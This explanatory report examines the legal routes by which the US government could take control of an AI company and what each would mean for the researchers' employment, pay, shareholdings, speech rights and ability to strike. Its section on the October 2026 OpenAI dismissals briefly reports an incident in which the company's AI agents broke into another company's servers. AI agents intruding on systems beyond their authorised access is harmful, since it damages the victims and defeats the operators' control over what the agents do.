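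| New statute | Whatever Congress passes | Whomever Congress chooses | Whomever Congress chooses |

### Orders under the Defense Production Act

As of December 5, 2026, most of the Defense Production Act of 1950 is due to expire on December 11. The Act has always needed periodic renewal, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains. A stopgap funding law (text in the Congressional Record on GovInfo) postponed the expiration from September 30. The House passed it on September 1 and it became law the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Act could lapse again, as it did in October and November 2025.

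The original Act had seven sets of powers, but Congress let four of them expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group. The expired powers included requisitioning property, setting wage ceilings and settling labor disputes. A president therefore could not use today's Act to take over a company or settle a strike there. The Act also bars wage controls unless Congress approves them by joint resolution, so officials could not use it to set researchers' pay on their own.

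The main power left is in Title I, which lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and perform them ahead of other work. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* limits this power to contracts "other than contracts of employment." The government could tell an AI company to serve the Pentagon before its other customers, but it could not use this power to stop a researcher from leaving for a job at another company. The company would still employ its staff and assign their work.

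The dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 concerned how far Title I goes. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use." He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until that Friday to comply. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) quoted people familiar with the meeting, who described threats to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Act to obtain its software without its agreement.

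The law professor Alan Rozenshtein analyzed the threat the next day in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), which distinguished two demands the government might make.

The milder demand was for the same model without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this was an existing product on new terms, and cite its power under Title I to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary. Anthropic could answer that it did not offer an unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government was demanding a new product. The Act does not clearly authorize such a demand, and by default its regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government.

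The government might also have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the limits built into the model itself. Rozenshtein thought this looked much more like a new product. He compared it to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to do so. The comparison is limited because the FBI had relied on a weaker statute. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled free speech question, because a company's choices in training a model may count as its own expression.

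An order to retrain Anthropic's models would affect staff far more than a change of contract terms. The order would go to the company, and its managers would have to find researchers willing to carry it out. If federal officials closely directed the retraining, those researchers might count as government employees under the Federal Tort Claims Act while they did it.

The government never tested these arguments in court, because it labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk instead. Rozenshtein had pointed out before the deadline that the two threats were hard to reconcile. An order under the Act would have implied that the military needed Anthropic's technology, while the label implied that the company was a danger to the military. He also thought the legal uncertainty might help the government, since a credible threat can change a company's behavior without a court ruling.

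The Act's other powers are less coercive. Title III lets the government pay for production through loans, purchases and subsidies, and the Trump administration has used it heavily for energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants. An AI company could receive similar support for a data center without its staff changing employers. Title VII lets the government set up a pool of industry executives it can call into government service, but they have to volunteer.

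Congress may narrow the Act. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but as of August the Senate had no version. The change would not have protected Anthropic from a president willing to declare a national emergency.

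### Seizure after a refused defense order

The 1948 law that Clark cited is now section 3816 of title 50, and it is the nearest thing to the wartime seizure power that a president could use today without a war. The full text is in the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*. Seizure comes at the end of a procedure:

1. The president decides that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces.
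2. He places an order with a company that can produce them, or that could readily convert its facilities to do so.
3. If the order would cost more than $25 million, he must first notify the armed services committees of both houses and wait through 60 days of continuous session. Either house can pass a resolution disapproving the order.
4. If the company refuses the order, delivers late or fails to supply the right goods at the negotiated or legally determined price, he may take immediate possession of its plant or other facility. Any government agency may then operate it to produce what the government requires.

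The single-house veto in the third step is probably unenforceable, because the Supreme Court struck down such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). It is less clear whether the waiting period would survive without the veto. Even if the waiting period survived, a president might avoid it with a smaller order, since the $25 million limit applies to the order, not to the value of what he later seizes.

The phrase "articles or materials" is a bigger obstacle. Title I of the Defense Production Act also covers services, but section 3816 doesn't mention them, and an AI company that answers customers' requests over the internet looks like a service business. The government could order a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and argue that the copy is an article. A special military version would fit the law better than general access to a commercial model, because section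 3816 covers only purchases that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces.

The president also takes possession of a "plant, mine, or other facility," which is less than a whole company. An AI company might own some of its computers and rent the rest from a cloud provider that had never refused an order. Seizing the company's offices would give the government very little if the model ran on the rented computers.

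Section 3816 has one clause on the staff, which provides that the section does not override any state or federal laws on the "health, safety, security, or employment standards of employees" at a seized facility. A worker could cite this to keep her state's minimum wage or safety rules, and it is consistent with the staff remaining privately employed. But Congress didn't specify who would employ them. "Employment standards" most naturally means rules on matters such as pay and hours, so it is doubtful that the clause protects union rights or prevents an injunction against a strike.

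Another clause supports the government's claim to be the employer. It requires the government to pay "fair and just compensation" as rental for a seized facility, which suggests that the government would rent the facility from its owners and run it itself. That arrangement would be closer to the one for the railroads in 1918 than to the one for the coal mines. An agency that paid both the rent and the staff would also satisfy Justices Black and Douglas's condition, that the government operate for its own account, more easily than Krug did.

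A court might well treat the researchers as government employees for the purpose of an injunction if an official also set their pay, but the result would be much harder to predict if the agency left pay and daily management to the company.

Willfully refusing to fill an order, or to give it the priority the president has set, is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. The penalty applies to the person or company that received the order and to the company's officers. Executives therefore have a strong reason to comply before any seizure, and if they do, their staff would stay with the company.

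When the country is at war or war is imminent, a separate law, 10 USC 2538, lets the president seize the manufacturing plants of companies that disobey government orders.

### A government shareholding

The government could also buy shares or accept them as a gift. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately suggesting a government stake to administration officials well before Senator Bernie Sanders made his own public proposal. In April 2026 Altman outlined a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share in growth from AI.

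Shares carry votes, so a large enough stake would let the government choose the company's board. The board would appoint the managers, and the company would still employ and pay its staff. Researchers might be given new priorities, but their contracts would stay the same.

If the government took even a 90 percent stake, staff would keep their private-sector bargaining rights, because the National Labor Relations Act's exclusion for government corporations covers only wholly owned ones.

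A company might welcome a government shareholder. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, argue that AI companies expect to get back more in favorable policies than they would give up in shares, because the government would want to protect its investment. (Sanders here is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) They recommend taxing the companies' energy use and building publicly run AI instead of taking shares. If they are right about the companies' motives, a stake might give the government less control than its size suggests.

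### A conservatorship

In a conservatorship, a government agency takes over the powers of a company's board and shareholders. The best-known examples are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that buy home loans from lenders. In September 2008, when both were close to failure, the Federal Housing Finance Agency took over the powers of their directors, officers and shareholders under a law Congress had passed that summer. The Treasury promised the companies money in return for a large financial stake.

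The agency can run the companies directly, but it appointed new chief executives and left most daily business to them. The staff remained employees of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Congress froze the chief executives' compensation in 2015, but they too stayed on the companies' payrolls. The conservatorships were meant to be temporary but were still in place more than sixteen years later.

No agency has this power over AI companies. The 2008 law covers Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks, and a separate law covers failing banks. Congress could pass a similar law for AI companies, perhaps one triggered by a dangerous loss of control over an AI system instead of by financial failure.

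A conservatorship would offer staff continuity, because a conservator acts with the company's own rights and powers. It would inherit their employment contracts and could change them only as the company could, unless Congress gave it more power. The Norris-LaGuardia Act should also apply to it as it does to a private employer. A government lawyer might still quote Chief Justice Vinson on "ultimate control," which a conservator certainly has, to argue that the government is the employer. The staff's best reply would then be Justice Frankfurter's comparison with railroads in receivership, although the Court rejected his view on this point in 1947.

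### A government laboratory run by a contractor

The Department of Energy owns Los Alamos National Laboratory and pays a contractor to run it. The University of California ran it from 1943 until 2006, when a private company in which the university was a partner took over. Most of the staff moved to the new company's payroll. They continued the same research for the department in the same buildings, and the move did not make them federal employees.

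The department sets the laboratory's purpose, funds it and evaluates the results. The contractor hires, manages and pays the scientists. This arrangement is largely a choice, because the department runs another of its laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, with its own staff, who are federal employees.

To turn an AI company into such a laboratory, the government would have to buy its computers and models, or take them under a law that allowed it to do so with compensation. It could then hire the company's former managers as the contractor. The Army did something similar at S. A. Woods when it brought in the Murray Company.

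This route would let the government own the technology while the staff kept private-sector salaries. The government would also be less likely to be liable for the staff's negligence, since the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes contractors. But if the contractor only passed on officials' orders, it would invite the argument that Reynolds made about its Navy plant, an argument the Fifth Circuit did not resolve.

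### A new statute

Congress could authorize a takeover and settle the staff's status in the same law. It made airport screeners federal employees when the government took over airport security, but it didn't do the same for passenger train workers when it created Amtrak.

By 1970 private railroads were losing a lot of money on passenger trains. Congress created Amtrak to take over the service and specified that it would not be "a department, agency, or instrumentality" of the United States. When Amtrak began running trains in May 1971, the private railroads supplied most of the crews under contract. Many of those workers moved to Amtrak's payroll in the 1980s. They came under the labor law that covers private railroads, which allows strikes after lengthy mediation.

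Congress's description of a company does not settle its constitutional status. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued Amtrak for refusing to display his political billboard. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes, because the government had created it for public goals and kept permanent control of its board. Amtrak's workers were still not civil servants. A nationalized AI company on this model might likewise have to respect its staff's freedom of speech, as a government body must, while employing them as a private company would.

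Before September 2001, airlines paid private security companies to screen passengers. Two months after the attacks, Congress transferred the job to a new federal agency, now the Transportation Security Administration. The law required screeners to be federal employees "as defined in section 2105 of title 5", the civil service definition that Acosta and his colleagues could not meet. Formal appointments were therefore part of the plan from the start.

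The 2001 law that federalized airport screening did not automatically make existing screeners federal employees. They had to apply for the new jobs and meet new standards, including United States citizenship, and many experienced screeners did not qualify. The law also let the head of the Transportation Security Administration set screeners' terms of employment despite other federal personnel laws. He used this power in January 2003 to deny them collective bargaining, a right federal employees usually have, and a later head of the agency allowed it in 2011.

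Congress also made an exception that lets an airport ask for private screeners under a federal contract. The contractor must provide pay and benefits at least as good as the government's. Screeners who do the same job under the same federal rules can therefore be either civil servants or company employees.

| | Amtrak, 1970 | Airport screeners, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer under the law | Amtrak or the railroads under contract | The federal government, with an exception for contractors |
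| How staff moved | Gradually, partly by transfer from the railroads | By applying for new federal jobs |
| Labor law | The law for private railroads | Terms largely set by the head of the agency |
| Main risk for staff | Government control without civil service protection | Failing to qualify, or losing bargaining rights |

For an AI company, the Amtrak model would be quicker and would disrupt research less. The screener model gives the government a direct say over who does the work, which might matter more to officials worried about spies or about staff who object to military uses. But it would be much riskier, because the government could train new screeners within a year but could not easily replace half of a leading AI company's researchers if they were lost to a citizenship rule.

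### The 2026 debate on public control

The administration's policy is much milder than a takeover. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies (*What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, 2026). Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters, 2026). Under the accord, the companies stay in charge of their staff and will employ the new safety teams.

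Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted a few years ago that by 2026 or 2027 Washington would be considering a government-led program to build highly capable AI. Wong and Shroff, writing in The Atlantic in April 2026, described a "soft nationalization" in which the government gains influence through board seats, military contracts and officials placed inside the companies. They also noted that a full takeover would face constitutional obstacles, including the duty to pay for seized property. Under soft nationalization, the staff would still have a private employer, at least until the officials began to direct their work.

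According to the Cairo Review, whether a government takes total control will depend on how dangerous it thinks AI has become and on sudden advances in the technology. A takeover might therefore happen quickly, under whatever law was available, which is a reason to settle the staff's status beforehand.

Supporters of nationalization disagree about why it is needed. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich owners should not control. After readers took this as a call to rescue the companies, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that he would never bail out their owners, and proposed giving them "$20 and bus fare." Congress could not adopt that price for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

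Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public should own AI companies' products because they were built from humanity's collective work, and that any rescue with public money should bring public ownership. Taking over a company during a rescue would avoid much of the problem of compensating shareholders, because a bankrupt company's shares are cheap, but its staff would already be worried about their pay.

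Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership, always on similar grounds such as safety and job protection. That pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show that the danger is exaggerated this time. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), finds it absurd that politicians who called their opponents socialists now want the government to own parts of private companies.

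### Clauses on staff for a takeover law

The gaps in the earlier laws suggest what Congress would need to write into a new one:

- A named employer for each purpose. The law should identify the employer under the civil service laws, the National Labor Relations Act, the Federal Tort Claims Act and the injury compensation laws. Section 23 of the coal mine regulations left a gap that the Supreme Court filled against the miners.
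- A rule on appointments. If staff are to become civil servants, the law should specify who appoints them and when, what happens to those who decline, and whether noncitizens can stay.
- Responsibility for pay. Someone must set salaries, someone must fund them, and the law should cover unpaid wages and promised shares from before the takeover. It should also settle whether staff can collect the kind of late-payment penalty that Ault lost.
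- The right to bargain, and with whom. A clause could require whoever controls pay to negotiate over it, so that officials could not refer a union to the owners as Krug did.
- An express rule on strikes and injunctions. Congress could apply the Norris-LaGuardia Act to the seized company or exclude it, so that a court did not have to work out the answer from a law passed in 1932.
- The right to resign, including whether it covers people who leave together.
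- Terms for the end of government control. Staff would need to know whether they return to the old company, whether their time under the government counts toward seniority and pensions, and whether the owners must keep any raises that officials granted.

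## What would change for AI researchers appointed to federal jobs

Congress could follow the airport screener model and write a takeover law that appoints an AI company's staff to federal jobs. The researchers would be federal employees under the civil service laws, which would limit their pay, the shares they could hold and their ownership of their work. Some of the noncitizens might not get a job. The staff would also gain some protection for their speech and, after a year or two, better protection against dismissal than most private employees have.

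### Pay

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees, stops at $197,200 in 2026, the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule in the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*. *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*, by the office's director (Kupor, 2025), gives higher limits for senior scientists. Their basic pay can reach $228,000 if their agency has a certified system for appraising performance, and their total pay, including bonuses, can reach $292,300.

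The main exception is "critical position pay," for jobs that need an extremely high level of expertise. *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (Kupor, 2026) announced looser rules for it in August. With OPM's permission, an agency can pay up to $253,100, and the director can approve more if market data justify it. In May 2026 President Trump approved up to 400 of these posts at up to $400,000 each, but only for investment programs related to national security. A researcher who trains models would not obviously qualify.

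Anthropic spends far more per employee than any of these limits. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports an average cost of $106,920 a month per employee in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year.

| Federal limit in 2026 | Amount | Share of Anthropic's average yearly cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule | $197,200 | 15% |
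| Senior scientific post, basic pay | $228,000 | 18% |
| Critical position, default limit | $253,100 | 20% |
| Senior scientific post, total pay | $292,300 | 23% |
| National security investment post | $400,000 | 31% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the government. According to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), the company's figure covers 5,300 employees and includes benefits and payroll taxes, while the federal limits leave out the government's contributions to pensions and health insurance. A few very large pay packages may also raise the company's average.

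Anthropic pays its staff mostly in stock. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) gives $1.07 billion in stock compensation for the quarter, out of $1.7 billion in total staff costs. The remaining $630 million or so comes to about $475,000 a year per employee. The average Anthropic employee would therefore probably take a pay cut in a federal job even without counting the lost stock.

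OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that a few researchers earn more than $30 million a year. The $400,000 limit would be about 1 percent of their pay.

Critical position pay could not cover a whole company, because the law allows only 800 such posts across the government. OPM had authorized 65 of them in 2025, and its *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026) reports that only 25 people were receiving the extra pay. If agencies keep those 65 posts and fill the 400 that Trump approved, 335 remain, enough for about 6 percent of Anthropic's staff. An agency can also reduce or end the extra pay, and the employee cannot appeal if the agency told her beforehand that it was temporary.

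It is unclear how many researchers would leave over a pay cut. According to jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a leading AI company, a surprising share of the core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and care more about the mission and interesting problems than about money. A cut would matter more to newer staff, who may have mortgages and no comparable wealth.

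### Shares and outside pay

Section 208 of the federal criminal code prohibits a federal employee from taking a substantial part in an official matter that would directly and predictably affect her finances or those of her spouse or minor children. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or five years if she broke the law willfully.

The federal conflict-of-interest law covers fairly specific matters, such as a contract or a decision about one company. Some basic research might fall outside it. But the law would probably cover a decision to release the seized company's next model or sell it to the Pentagon, and a researcher with shares in the company would have to sell them or stay out of the decision. At a company with one main product, staying out of such decisions could leave a senior researcher with very little to do.

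A researcher could keep a small holding, because the ethics regulations let a federal employee work on a matter involving a company if she and her family own no more than $15,000 of its publicly traded stock. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives an estimated price of $70 to $78 a share. At that price, the exemption would cover about 200 shares, while Anthropic's stock compensation averaged about $200,000 per employee in a single quarter.

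The official who appointed the researcher can also waive section 208 for her in writing, after finding that her interest is not substantial enough to affect her work. An official probably could not honestly make that finding about a holding worth several million dollars in the company where the researcher works.

Congress lets federal employees defer capital gains tax on a forced sale. An employee can ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture before she sells. If she receives it and puts the proceeds into Treasury securities or approved diversified funds within 60 days, she pays no capital gains tax until she sells those investments. If her shares cost $1 million and are now worth $6 million, the certificate would postpone a $1 million tax bill at the top federal rate of 20 percent on long-term gains, before any surtax or state tax.

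The certificate does not postpone income tax on shares she receives as pay. It also does not protect her from a fall in the share price, and shares of a company the government has just seized might be worth much less than they were a month earlier.

The company could not make up the difference in salary, because section 209 of the same code makes it a crime for a private source to pay a federal employee for her government work, and for her to accept the money. The section exempts benefit plans from a former employer, including some pension and stock bonus plans. It also exempts people who serve the government without pay, like the wartime "dollar-a-year" men. Congress could use this second exception to appoint researchers at no salary while the company kept paying them, but section 208 would still apply to their shares.

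Stock that a researcher has not yet earned is a harder case. AI companies commonly grant shares that employees earn by staying for several years. If a researcher kept earning shares after her federal appointment, a prosecutor could argue that the company was paying her for federal work. Her lawyer might answer that the government now controlled the company, so its money did not come from outside the government. That argument would be stronger after a nationalization than after a seizure.

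The company might avoid the section 209 problem by giving a researcher her shares before she joins the government. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), Boeing had paid five employees who were leaving for federal jobs to make up for the income they expected to lose. The Supreme Court held that section 209 did not cover payments made before a person joined the government. A company with some warning of a takeover could therefore give employees their unearned shares the day before their appointments, though the employees might then have to sell the shares under section 208.

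### Noncitizens and security clearances

A 1976 executive order generally reserves jobs in the competitive service, where applicants compete under common hiring rules, for United States citizens and nationals. An agency may make an exception if it cannot find a qualified citizen. The order does not apply to the excepted service, which has its own hiring rules, and Congress or OPM could place the researchers there instead.

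A second obstacle is that Congress's spending laws regularly bar agencies from paying most noncitizens who work in the continental United States. The ban exempts some groups, including permanent residents who are seeking citizenship, and a separate statute exempts the Defense Department. If the Commerce Department took over an AI company, it might have to turn away a Canadian researcher on a work visa whom the Defense Department could keep.

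Nobody publishes a reliable count of the foreign nationals at leading AI companies. The closest figure comes from the think tank MacroPolo, which studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. These figures are for where people studied, and many who studied abroad have since become citizens or permanent residents. Even so, an AI company could lose a large part of its best staff under a strict citizenship rule.

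The rules for security clearances are stricter than the hiring rules. Under a 1995 executive order, only citizens can get full eligibility for classified information. A noncitizen with special expertise can get limited access for a particular project if there are compelling reasons, but only to information that the government would be willing to release to her country. Investigators must also be able to check the last ten years of her life. A British researcher might qualify for limited access, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly would not, because the United States releases very little classified information to China.

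Staff who stayed on the company's payroll would still face the clearance rules, which also cover contractors. jhallard expects classified work to put barriers between an AI company's staff who used to talk freely. But a private employer can keep an uncleared researcher on other work, while an agency has to let her go if it cannot lawfully pay her.

### Speech and the OpenAI dismissals

The First Amendment restricts the government but not private employers. A researcher who moved to a federal job would therefore gain limited First Amendment rights against her employer.

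The basic rule on public employees' speech comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). Marvin Pickering, a teacher in Illinois, wrote to a newspaper criticizing how his school board had raised and spent money, and the board dismissed him. The Supreme Court ruled in his favor. Courts now ask whether a public employee spoke as a citizen on a matter of public concern. If so, they weigh the employee's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running an efficient workplace.

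In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Court held 5–4 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, so that test does not apply to such speech. Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles, had written a memo to his supervisors about what he considered serious misstatements in a search warrant affidavit. He claimed that they then retaliated against him.

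A recent dispute at OpenAI shows how these rules might apply to AI researchers. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information," and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

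The researchers disputed this. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's servers. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

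If OpenAI had been a federal agency, Korbak's answer would have damaged his constitutional claim. Under *Garcetti*, the more clearly it was his job to talk to METR, the less the First Amendment would have protected what he told it. Balesni would have had much the same problem. The researchers' letter looks more like the one in *Pickering*, but they wrote it after losing their jobs, so it cannot have been the reason for the dismissals.

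AI researchers would probably have stronger whistleblower protection as federal employees. Federal law protects an employee who discloses what she reasonably believes shows lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety." Since 2012 it has expressly covered disclosures made as part of an employee's normal duties, although someone whose main job is to investigate and report wrongdoing has more to prove. If the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the agency must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

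An employee can make a protected disclosure to anyone, including a journalist or an outside evaluator, unless the information is classified or a law specifically forbids its release. The Supreme Court read the second exception narrowly in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, had told a reporter about a plan to cut back on marshals for overnight flights. The agency's regulations prohibited the disclosure, but the Court held that a regulation was not a "law" for this purpose.

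An agency that dismissed a researcher for breaking its policy on sensitive information would face the same objection. But it might also rely on a criminal statute that prohibits federal employees from disclosing trade secrets without authorization. Much of what an AI researcher knows is a trade secret, so the exception could cover many disclosures by researchers at a seized company.

Nobody outside OpenAI can apply these tests properly, because the public accounts do not include what the three researchers told METR. The researchers may have disclosed a danger or shared details that any employer would want to protect.

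The researchers had fewer protections as private employees. Employers in California can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, though not for an illegal one. A state law passed in 2025 protects safety staff at large AI developers who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if they report it to the authorities or to certain people within the company, so it would not cover a report to METR. An appointed researcher would probably lose this protection, because a state ordinarily cannot regulate how the federal government treats its own employees.

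The Hatch Act also limits federal employees' political activity. They may not run for office in partisan elections, and they generally may not ask people for political donations, even in their free time.

### Inventions and code

Under an order President Truman signed in 1950, the government generally owns an invention that a federal employee makes during working hours, with government equipment or in connection with her duties. This would change little for most AI researchers, who have already signed their inventions over to their employers. They might gain slightly, because an agency that licenses an invention must give the inventor at least 15 percent of the royalties, up to a yearly limit.

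The change in who owns inventions would matter more to the company's owners than to the researchers. After a seizure, the owners would still own the company's earlier patents, but the government would own whatever the newly appointed staff invented. By the time the owners got the company back, its models might depend on both, and they and the government would have to negotiate a license.

Federal law gives no copyright protection within the United States to work that a federal employee prepares as part of her official duties. If appointed researchers wrote the training software for a new model, the government could keep the code secret, but it could not use American copyright law to stop others from copying the code if it leaked. Code written by a contractor's staff can be copyrighted, and the contractor can transfer the copyright to the government.

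### Protection against dismissal

An agency can fire a federal employee with full protection only for a reason that promotes "the efficiency of the service." It must usually give her 30 days' notice and a chance to answer, and she can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Most private employees in the United States have no comparable protections.

Newly appointed researchers would have to wait for this protection. New federal employees normally serve a probationary or trial period of one or two years, and time at a private company would not count toward it unless Congress provided otherwise. Under an order President Trump issued in April 2025, a new employee's job ends automatically when the period does, unless the agency certifies that keeping the employee is in the public interest. Before the order, employees kept their jobs if the agency took no action.

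A second change affects people in jobs that influence policy. In February 2026 OPM completed its rules for Schedule Policy/Career, a new category into which the president can move such jobs. It estimated that about 50,000 positions would be affected. People in them lose the usual dismissal procedures and the right to appeal to the board, and must rely on their own agency to enforce the whistleblower rules. An ordinary engineer seems unlikely to fall into this category. The head of a safety team who advised officials on whether to release a model might well fall into it, and the public would particularly want to hear that person's warnings.

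Researchers whose jobs require a security clearance would also have weaker protection against dismissal. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. If an agency revoked a researcher's clearance and dismissed her for lacking it, she could appeal the dismissal to the board, but the board could check little more than whether the agency had followed the right procedure.

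### What Congress could waive

Congress made most of these rules and could change them for the staff of a seized company. In 2004, for example, it lifted the ordinary salary limit for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. The authority has since paid its chief executive more than $8 million in some years.

| Rule | Source | Who could relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay limits | Statutes | Congress, or OPM for a limited number of posts |
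| Conflicts of interest and outside pay | Criminal statutes | Congress; officials can also waive section 208 for individuals |
| Limits on appointing noncitizens | A 1976 order and spending laws | The president for the order, Congress for both |
| Clearance rules | A 1995 order | The president, and perhaps Congress in part |
| *Pickering* rights | The First Amendment | Nobody can reduce them, though Congress can add protection |
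| Ownership of inventions and code | A 1950 order and statutes | Congress, or the president for the order |
| Dismissal procedures | Statutes and regulations | Congress, within constitutional limits |

The clearance row is uncertain because presidents claim a constitutional power to decide who sees national security secrets, and *Egan* gives that claim some support. The limit in the last row comes from *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). If a law gives public employees a right to keep their jobs unless there is cause to dismiss them, the Constitution entitles them to notice and a chance to respond before they are dismissed. Congress could decline to give researchers that right, but if it granted the right, it could not let officials skip those steps.

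A waiver would not always be wise. Section 208 exists to stop officials from making public decisions for private gain, and an exemption for AI researchers would let people with millions of dollars in a company's stock decide how the government uses that company's products. Exemptions from pay rules would also cause resentment, since a scientist earning $190,000 at a federal laboratory would reasonably question why a colleague was paid five times as much.

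A government that mainly wanted to keep the staff could avoid most of these changes by appointing very few of them. If the researchers still worked for the company or a contractor, they could keep their salaries and shares, and the noncitizens could continue unclassified work. The government would lose some control, and it would have to write its own conflict-of-interest rules into the contract, because section 208 does not cover a contractor's staff. It could still appoint the few people who made decisions on its behalf, much as McAdoo did when he moved railroad managers into his agency in 1918.

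It might not need appointments to stop a strike either, since it got its 1946 injunction against the miners' union without them.

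## Strikes and slowdowns at a seized company

The government has used three legal tools to keep people at work in businesses it controls. From 1943 to 1947 it could prosecute anyone who organized a stoppage at a seized plant. It can still ask a judge for an injunction by arguing that it employs the workers, as it did in the coal case. It can also dismiss and prosecute federal employees who strike. Each tool applies to different people, so a researcher at a seized AI company might face an injunction even if striking would not be a crime for that researcher.

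### The criminal ban of 1943

Section 6 of the War Labor Disputes Act, in the text on GovInfo, applied to any plant, mine or facility "in the possession of the United States." It was a crime to instigate, induce or encourage anyone to interfere with its operation by a lockout, strike, slowdown or other interruption. It was also a crime to direct such an interruption, or to provide money for it or for strike benefits. A willful violation carried a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

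An individual did not break the law "by reason only of his having ceased work." A miner who stayed home therefore committed no crime, but the union officer who told him to stay home did, and so did the treasurer who paid him strike benefits. This left a gap in the law when workers needed no instructions to strike, as with miners who already followed a rule of "no contract, no work."

The ban depended on who possessed the plant, so a prosecutor did not have to prove who employed the strikers. The Act's definitions are some evidence that Congress thought of these workers as private employees. The Act defines "employer" and "employee" as the National Labor Relations Act does, and that law does not count the United States as an employer. Section 5 let "a majority of the employees" at a seized plant apply for better terms, which would fit badly with those definitions if seizure had made the United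 States the employer.

At war plants the government had not seized, section 8 required the workers' representative to give notice of a serious dispute and required production to continue for thirty days. The National Labor Relations Board then held a secret ballot on whether the employees would permit a stoppage. In *France Packing Co. v. Dailey* (1948), a federal appeals court rejected the argument that this limit on strikes amounted to involuntary servitude. The court saw "a wide distinction" between a worker who quits his job and workers who halt production to win a point. On that reasoning, Congress could probably have punished strikers at seized plants too, but it chose not to.

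Criminal penalties rarely ended wartime strikes. In August 1944, white transit workers in Philadelphia walked out because the company was about to employ Black workers as motormen. Roosevelt had the Army seize the transit system, sent 8,000 soldiers, and threatened to draft any striker who was not back within 48 hours. Prosecutors charged some of the leaders under the 1943 Act, but the soldiers and the draft threat had already broken the strike.

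The ban lapsed with the rest of the Act in mid-1947, as a note in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010) records. The 1948 law on companies that refuse defense orders has no equivalent clause on strikes.

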